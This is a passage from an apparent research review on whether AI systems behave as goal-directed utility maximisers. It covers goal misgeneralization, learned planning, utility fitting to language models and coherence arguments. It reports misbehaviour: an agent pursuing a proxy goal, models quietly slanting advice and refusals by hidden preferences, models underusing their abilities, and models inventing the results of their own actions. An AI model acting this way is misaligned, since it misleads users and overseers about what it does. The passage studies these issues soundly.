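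"Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fitted everything the original network had done in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

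Another of their games tests whether an agent values something only as a means. The player collects keys to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have left the spare ones behind.

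The finished CoinRun network fails the test for having the coin as its goal, but the training process passes it. When the researchers reran training with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the new network pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere.

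A score for how well some goal predicts behaviour would not have shown whether the agent was heading for the goal's new position or its old one. In a small simulated grid, Langosco and colleagues computed the probability that a path came from an agent with a goal, and it was 0.9999 for paths to either position.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the network anticipates anything. A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour as a plan to reach the far end. Langosco and colleagues say they did not investigate whether the network had learned an optimisation process of its own.

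### Looking for plans inside trained networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such processes directly in the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

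In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles in which a network's learned preferences for certain kinds of move override the result of its look-ahead.

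More detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. They could read from the network's activity which way it would next push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes from both ends and revised them when they were blocked.

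To test whether the network used these routes, they built levels with a short path and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short path as one it would never take and to direct it towards the long one. When they altered the last layer, the player took the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. Boxes went the long way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random alterations. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

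Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five steps before its first move. The routes improved during the wait, as we would expect if the network was searching. In some levels, they made walls appear or disappear, and the network changed its routes in response as it chose its moves, even though it had stopped learning.

The adaptation probably has limits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network of this kind extends its plans, and finds that some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position. Those connections are fixed once training ends, so if a push began to move boxes two squares instead of one, the network would presumably keep planning by the old rule.

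Evidence of planning is more mixed in language models, which generate text one small piece at a time. A common test is to have a model complete a rhyming couplet, because it could choose the rhyme in advance or only when it reaches the last word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit", and suppressing that representation changed the line it wrote.

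Researchers disagree about how common this is:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that larger Qwen-3 models choose a rhyme in advance, but finds little sign that they shape the earlier words to lead up to it.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line in three families of models. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that activity when it wrote the rhyme.

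Ma and Rui's result is a reason to be cautious about the others, because a network may not use the information that a researcher can read from it. But they intervened at only a few places, so the other models could be using a plan stored elsewhere.

A plan that a model writes down is even weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board. In one game, the model wrote that its move would force the opponent to block and so lead to a win. The move was optimal, but the same text misdescribed the board, including how many pieces were on it, so the written reasoning probably did not produce the move.

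### Could a lookup table pass?

A machine could pass any finite set of tests by looking up the correct answers in a table. If we test a mouse-like machine by moving the cheese in a hundred ways, a table with a hundred entries is enough. The machine would seem to adapt to the consequences of its actions, but it would not be anticipating or learning anything.

One defence is to choose the tests at random after the machine is finished. Suppose each test has four possible answers, only one of them right, and the machine's table covers 1% of the possible tests. If the machine guesses on the rest, it passes a single test about 26% of the time, and its chance of passing twenty in a row is about one in 600 billion.

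A table that covered every possible history would be safe from this, but nobody could build one for a rich environment. A machine that receives one yes-or-no observation per second has 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after five minutes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that responds well to so many histories has to use some shorter method that works for most of them.

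This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the shorter method involves working out consequences. The twitching robot's policy also covers every history and takes one line to write down. "Go right" was a short method too, and it worked on 100,000 levels. The physical limit rules out enormous tables, but not simple shortcuts that work until something changes.

A theorem narrows the possibilities for systems that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. On each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show how to extract from its policy an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

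√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its action which one is more likely to succeed. If P is one half, an agent that does half as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps must yield an estimate within about 0.07 of P. The theorem assumes that the agent can see its environment's full state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policies of agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need not reveal any of these probabilities.

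The CoinRun network had only one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not rule out tables, since it holds for any policy, however the agent implements it. A table that achieved all of these goals would contain the same information about the world, spread across its entries.

If such a table also had the right entry for every change in the world, its behaviour would never differ from a planner's. The same would be true of the list from the householder's aunt if it covered every possible risk of fire.

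## What these tests show about language models

A language model will answer thousands of questions about what it prefers, so researchers can fit a utility function to one far more easily than to a mouse. A good fit shows that the model's answers are consistent with each other. To find out whether the utility function affects what the model does, researchers have to test whether it predicts the model's behaviour in other tasks, or whether the model acts differently when different outcomes are at stake.

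### Fitting utilities to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

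They then treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². On this assumption, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the variances add up to 1 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If the means differ by 2, it should do so 98% of the time.

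The fitted description uses 1,000 numbers to cover all 124,750 pairs of outcomes. It predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among three outcomes. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of them. The researchers fixed the set of outcomes before asking any questions, so the answers could have refuted the description, but those from the large models did not.

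However, a consistent ranking need not reflect anything the model wants. In another experiment, reported in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to put names in alphabetical order as a control. The models did so almost perfectly, so a utility function that favours names early in the alphabet would fit their rankings very well.

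Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices between lotteries. If a model's fitted utilities are −1 for $0 and 1 for $100, it should choose an even chance of either as often as it would choose an outcome with a utility of 0. The average departure from this rule was smaller for larger models. This also held when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when one outcome was that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election and the others named individual candidates. In those tests, the average error had a correlation of −0.68 with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

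This result is harder to achieve than a lack of cycles. The gaps between the fitted utilities come from how often the model picks one sure outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply that those gaps will also predict choices between lotteries, so a perfectly coherent agent could fail the test.

To check whether models value some outcomes as a means to others, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. They compared the utility of each starting situation with the average utility of its possible endings, weighted by probability. The two matched more closely in larger models. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it was not automatic.

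The experiment that came closest to testing behaviour used open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with their highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases. Utilities fitted to choices between two lettered options therefore also predict most of these models' free answers. But the answers are still statements about a hypothetical choice, not actions.

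In the finding that drew most attention, saving one Japanese life had about the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as saving ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this by fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then working out how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. If someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it has any such preference, its answer may be no.

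### How answers depend on the question

Asking every question in both orders stops a preference for the letter A from looking like a preference for an outcome, but it also hides how strong the preference for the letter is. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it appears indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave the same answer more reliably when the presentation changed, so this problem matters less for them.

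In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured such effects in five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format of 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries. The researchers also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they allowed indifference as an answer.

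Forcing a choice can produce a consistent ranking from a simple habit of breaking ties. Someone who values all lives equally, but always names the poorer country when she has to pick one group, will never choose in a cycle. That habit alone would not lead her to save one person instead of nine, so it cannot by itself explain GPT-4o's exchange rates, but it could explain much of the consistency in the model's ranking.

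In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of neutral answers in 24 models. They first asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which acting on one value meant neglecting another. Each exercise produced a ranking of the values, and they compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

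The correlation for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, was about 0.2 when both exercises forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the ranking then used only the comparisons where it took a side. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Many models then gave neutral answers to most dilemmas, so the ranking depended on the few where they took a side.

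A low correlation in the last case is therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. The neutral answers, "equal preference" and "depends", are more informative. Models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time in the abstract comparisons. "Equal preference" is compatible with the completeness axiom, which allows indifference. "Depends" may be too, since how much privacy matters depends on the case, and a model could still have complete preferences over fully described outcomes. But then a ranking of privacy against truthfulness is not a utility function over outcomes.

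Other experiments found that models chose consistently based on what the options contained, but were also swayed by how the options were presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investment portfolios rarely chose in cycles and generally respected the trade-off between risk and return. But they weighted two identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. We could describe these models as coherent by counting "the portfolio listed first" as a separate outcome, as we did for the Allais chooser, but that description would rule out very little behaviour.

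Context can change a model's choices without the change being a mistake. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, had models divide money between themselves and another party. Most models split it equally, and their choices showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people's choices in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social setting, the models moved towards taking the larger payoff. A person might also share with a stranger but not when the other party appears only as a variable in an equation, and her utility function could easily depend on that difference. In practice, though, a utility function fitted in one setting may not apply in another.

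A prompt can also change which preferences a model has. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks, then found a direction in each network's internal activity that predicted those utilities. Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones along this direction when the model acted as its usual assistant character, but higher when it played an evil character.

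Mazeika and colleagues had also read utilities from networks' activity, but that alone does not show that the networks use them. The persona study altered the activity along that direction, which changed what the models did. This is evidence that something like a utility affects their behaviour, although the utilities seem to belong to the character the model is playing.

### Whether rankings predict conduct

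Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model's ranking of possible donation recipients carried over to separate conversations in which nobody mentioned its preferences. They used 72 recipients and five leading models from two companies, which they did not name. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs of recipients five times. Each also wrote out a complete ranking of 36 of the recipients, which had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking from the paired comparisons.

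The models' rankings of recipients closely predicted their advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the correlation between a model's preferences and its recommendations was 0.94 to 0.98. When a user had $100,000 to divide, it was 0.80 to 0.91. Models also declined to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, and their reasons for declining varied with the recipients' rank. In three of the five models, 51–61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients cited the user's right to make a personal decision, compared with 96–99% for the highest-ranked quarter.

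This shows that a preference can affect users without their knowing it. Still, Slama and colleagues obtained the ranking by asking a question close to "Which of these should I give to?", and their prompt told the model that they knew the decision was subjective.

A harder test was whether models worked better for recipients they preferred. Each model answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages and was told that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate. Even the largest effect was tiny, with accuracy rising from 88.9% for that model's least preferred recipient to 89.5% for its most preferred.

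Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in longer tasks that required tools, including 16 hacking challenges. They used only ten recipients for these tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout, so their results concern quick responses more than deliberate plans.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models' preferences affect their effort. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over religions, animal species, countries and policies. For the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting, so by the standard of consistency they were excellent.

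Each model then wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For one piece in each pair, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and for the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promise. The same procedure tested three other changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first version named, excluding ties.

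| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

The first row is based on 8,400 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The outcomes a model reliably chose when asked had at most a slight effect on how well it wrote.

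Does this mean that the models do not maximise the fitted utilities? Suppose extra effort would raise an entry's chance of winning from 50% to 60% but lower utility by 1 unit. A maximiser would make the effort for an outcome worth 30, where the better chance adds 3 units, but not for one worth 5, where it adds 0.5. If effort did not lower utility, the maximiser would do its best in both cases, and we would see no difference. But then urging the models to do well should not have helped, and it did, even though the prompts with and without the urging both promised money for a children's hospital.

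The models may not have believed in the sponsor. If so, the promise would not have changed the expected utility of good writing, and we would learn little from the experiment about what a model would do for a real reward. The last row is some evidence against this, since mentioning a harmful cause did make the writing worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the unpleasant topic alone may have produced the effect.

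Preferences seem to matter more when the task is itself a choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models' preferences between sources of information can strongly affect their decisions, sometimes more than the information does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting lists in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in *Utility Engineering*, these preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, but here the choice had a consequence for the model. However, Wang and colleagues tested which task a model picks, which does not show how hard it will work once it has started.

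In games against other players, a utility function describes a language model's behaviour better when researchers fit it to the model's play than when they fit it to its questionnaire answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences from standard questionnaires do not consistently account for how models play. A description that combined a utility function with a tendency to make mistakes predicted new decisions better than one that assumed perfect planning, and it kept some of its predictive value in other games.

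### Whether models use their full ability

Another way to study conduct is to give a model a goal and see how fully it pursues it. A poor result could mean that the model lacks the ability, and the earlier measures of goal-directedness would count this against it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using all the skills it has shown elsewhere:

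goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It cannot see the heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement is typically off by 10%, so averaging several gives a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated agent's 18 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model would score 2/3.

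Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three to five blocks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step of a task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

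The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which were measuring, thinking through arrangements, building, and all three combined. This order did not simply follow ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

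This tests whether the assigned goal governs what a model does, and for these models it partly does. The test cannot rule out that a model fully maximises something else. Developers often train models to keep answers short, and a model that maximised some mix of brevity and tower height might do best by measuring each block once. That explanation would need its own test, such as measuring how much height a model gives up to save a line of text and then checking whether the same rate holds in another task. The models are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions.

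### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what happens when models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake each time, while a model that pursues no particular goal should make different ones. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

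Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers vary around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about as accurate. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence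 than a cause of it.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

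They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 25%. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an error-incoherence of 50%, although its variance is half as large.

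Bias is not always a sign of a wrong goal either, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objective was roughly right for these tasks. They warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as the model improves.

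Their paper also includes a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, first published in 2023. One group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal describes their behaviour. The more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. In his original essay, Sohl-Dickstein classed a thermostat as very coherent and not at all intelligent.

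The objection is that a thermostat looks coherent mainly because it does so little. People may have been ranking how simple something's behaviour is, and more intelligent agents usually behave less simply because they face more kinds of situation and have more ways to respond. The thermostat does badly on the test of changed consequences. Error-incoherence has the same weakness as people's rankings, because a thermostat that responds to every cold day by making the room colder scores 0, the most coherent score possible.

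## Whether exploitation and training turn agents into maximisers

The tests so far can help us decide whether a particular system is a maximiser, but not predict how common maximisers will be. According to a well-known argument, they will be common among capable agents, because an agent whose preferences violate the axioms keeps losing things it values, and sooner or later something will correct it.

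Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, illustrates the losses with a money pump like the one in which the woman with the orange lost threepence. A man would pay a cent for each of three swaps: an apple for a cherry, a cherry for a banana, and a banana for an apple. If he starts with an apple, a trader can sell him all three swaps and leave him with an apple and three cents less. He is worse off if he cares about fruit and money rather than whole histories.

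An agent can also waste resources without anyone swindling it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a treatment that saves one person, but refuses ten $100,000 treatments that would each save one person. Moving the money to those ten treatments would save nine more people. To rule out all such improvements, he has to use the same maximum price for a life throughout the hospital.

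These examples show that some patterns of preference lead to avoidable losses. To predict that agents will lose such preferences, we also need to know what would change them. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three possibilities. The agent may notice the problem and reform itself. Its designers, or a procedure that selects for success, may make it more coherent. Or more coherent agents may outcompete it.

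### When a money pump works

Giving up money for nothing is not always a mistake. Shah points out that the giver may value the recipient's happiness, or think the recipient will spend the money better. Even someone who cares only about fruit and money can sometimes avoid the money pump by thinking ahead.

Suppose the trader announces his three offers in advance and will leave as soon as the man refuses one. The man can work backwards. If he had the banana, he would pay for the apple. So if he traded the cherry for the banana, he would end up with the apple, and he prefers the cherry to the apple. He therefore buys the cherry and refuses the banana. This is a good trade, because he has paid one cent for a fruit he prefers to the one he started with.

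A more persistent trader can still exploit him. In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on people who think ahead, because the trader comes back even after a refusal. Suppose the trader will visit three times and each time offer the man whichever fruit he prefers to the one he has. In the table, the man has accepted every earlier offer and correctly predicts what he will do later.

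| Visit | Fruit he has | Final fruit if he accepts | Final fruit if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Apple | Banana |
| Second | Cherry | Apple | Banana |
| Third | Banana | Apple | Banana |

He prefers an apple to a banana, so he accepts each time and ends up with his original apple and three cents less. He could have kept the money by deciding beforehand to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, even though he would prefer to accept each time the trader arrived. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to such a plan is rational, but an agent that can do it need not lose money because of its circular preferences.

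We rarely meet traders who know our preferences this well, and we can usually walk away. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone should try to make her ethical views consistent when she could just do whatever seems most sensible in each case, and he is dissatisfied with the answer that consistency protects her from money pumps. The hospital administrator has a better reason to be consistent, because his inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths whether or not anyone exploits it.

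### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also violate the axioms by having incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo. She prefers Rome with an extra $20 to Rome alone, but still has no preference between Rome with $20 and Oslo. She is not indifferent between the two cities, because if she were, she would prefer Rome with the $20 to Oslo. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give Oslo the same utility as Rome both with and without the $20, while giving Rome a higher utility with the money than without it.

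This seems to expose her to another money pump. She starts with Rome and $20, swaps both for Oslo, and then swaps Oslo for Rome alone. She had no preference against either swap, but she ends up losing $20.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid this loss without completing her preferences. AI safety researchers had often claimed that certain theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse by the agent's own standards and sometimes does better. Thornley says no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not imply that agents who violate its axioms lose anything.

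In his counterexample, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The woman can swap Rome and $20 for Oslo, but must then refuse to swap Oslo for Rome alone, so she never loses the $20 for nothing. She still has no preference between the cities.

This works for any finite set of options, even if her preferences are incomplete, as long as they contain no cycles and she knows which plans are available. She can start with any plan and switch whenever another plan leads to something she prefers. Without cycles she can never return to a plan she has left, so she eventually reaches one she cannot improve on. If she sticks to it, her strategy is not dominated.

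An agent may need foresight to know which plans are available. Suppose the woman starts with Rome alone and can swap it for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome plus $20. If she sees only the first offer, she may refuse it and miss the $20. A comment under *Why Not Subagents?* defends a version of Thornley's approach, called the Caprice Rule, and accepts that the agent must recognise the whole sequence of trades. It then considers the reply that real agents are sometimes short-sighted, and so have an incentive to fill the gaps in their preferences. But an agent that cannot see two trades ahead may not see this incentive either, though its designers might, or it might learn from repeated losses.

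### Contracts inside the agent

*Why Not Subagents?* discusses a different reply, which it attributes to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. We can think of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. The committee changes something only if no member objects. Nobody can exploit such a committee, but it does not maximise a single utility function. Soares's reply is that the members would make contracts with each other until the committee maximised one.

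Suppose Ann and Ben form a committee in which each can veto any change. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two offers they receive. One would raise Ann's utility by 3 and lower Ben's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If they keep their vetoes, Ben blocks the first offer and Ann blocks the second, so neither gains anything. If they agree tonight to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. In carrying out this agreement, the committee would behave like a maximiser of the sum of their utilities.

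Thornley's approach leads to a similar result if we apply it to whole plans. Both members prefer accepting either offer to vetoing both, so vetoing both is a dominated plan. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore act like a maximiser when it can foresee its choices and plan them together.

But several plans can be undominated. Accepting only the offer that favours Ann gives her an expected gain of 1.5 and Ben an expected loss of 0.5. Ann prefers this to accepting either offer, so it is not dominated. A maximiser that gave Ann's utility more than three times the weight of Ben's would choose it. We can't tell from the members' preferences which plan they will agree on, and a contract covers only the choices they thought of when they made it. The reply also assumes that the gaps in an agent's preferences come from competing parts that can bargain with each other, which may not be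 true of the woman choosing between Rome and Oslo.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales assesses the general argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that an agent can do so only by acting as if it maximises expected utility, and that we should therefore model advanced AI this way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but he thinks we can learn from the way it fails how to model such systems.

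I think the distinction between being exploitable and being exploited matters here.

 An agent that keeps away from strangers offering fruit may never lose a cent, however circular its preferences are.

### What would do the reforming

Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but thinks it leaves the argument largely intact. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An agent whose behaviour we could describe as coherent may also still be incoherent given what it actually wants.

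In one of her examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the original one. If the program wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

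Grace also imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

This assumes we can identify an agent's preferences separately from its behaviour. In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody knows how to do that for a real agent, and compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. He argued that people do die if they take too much damage, and we could prove theorems about health points, but we still wouldn't know what a real person's health points were. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but said it wouldn't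 help anyone design an artificial liver. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to build AI.

The couples do have different preferences, and we could find that out by asking them. For a machine, we would need evidence about its internal workings, such as the routes that Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network. Without it, we can't tell whether a strange sequence of actions reflects a conflict that the machine has reason to resolve.

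In the same discussion, Shah and Grace largely agreed that coherence gives an agent some reason to pursue outcomes more consistently if it already cares somewhat about them, but no reason to start caring if it doesn't care about anything. Shah had originally argued against the claim that intelligence alone implies having goals, while Grace had taken the coherence argument to be about how agents with weak goals come to have strong ones.

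Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to change as little as necessary. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. She thinks it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a particular sequence of trades or something unrelated to balls. Settling on twelve would let it waste fewer balls and pursue its old aims more effectively. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives who undo one another's work.

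But an agent can fix a particular loss without becoming coherent in general. One commenter suggested that it might adopt a simple workaround for the one money pump it keeps encountering. The man with the fruit, for example, could refuse to trade fruit more than once a day. He would then lose at most a cent a day to the trader, though his preferences would still be circular.

Designers have reason to change an agent when its preferences conflict with their own, even if those preferences are coherent. Suppose a machine values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Grace points out that this is coherent, since the machine can care what day it is. But if its owner never wants to pay more than $12, she will want to change the machine after its first Tuesday. She might also keep an incoherent machine that serves her well.

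Competition also selects for coherence only imperfectly. An agent with coherent preferences for burning its money will do worse than one that loses three cents a year through inconsistent preferences about fruit. Competition favours agents that keep and use resources, and coherence helps them only to the extent that inconsistency would make them lose resources.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed if it starts with some goals, but that neither result is inevitable. Grace says we don't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, but that machines may be much easier to reform.

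### How people respond to losing money

Experiments on people give some idea of how strong the pressure can be. Many of them study preference reversals. In a typical case, a person chooses a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large prize, but sets a higher minimum price for selling the second bet than for selling the first.

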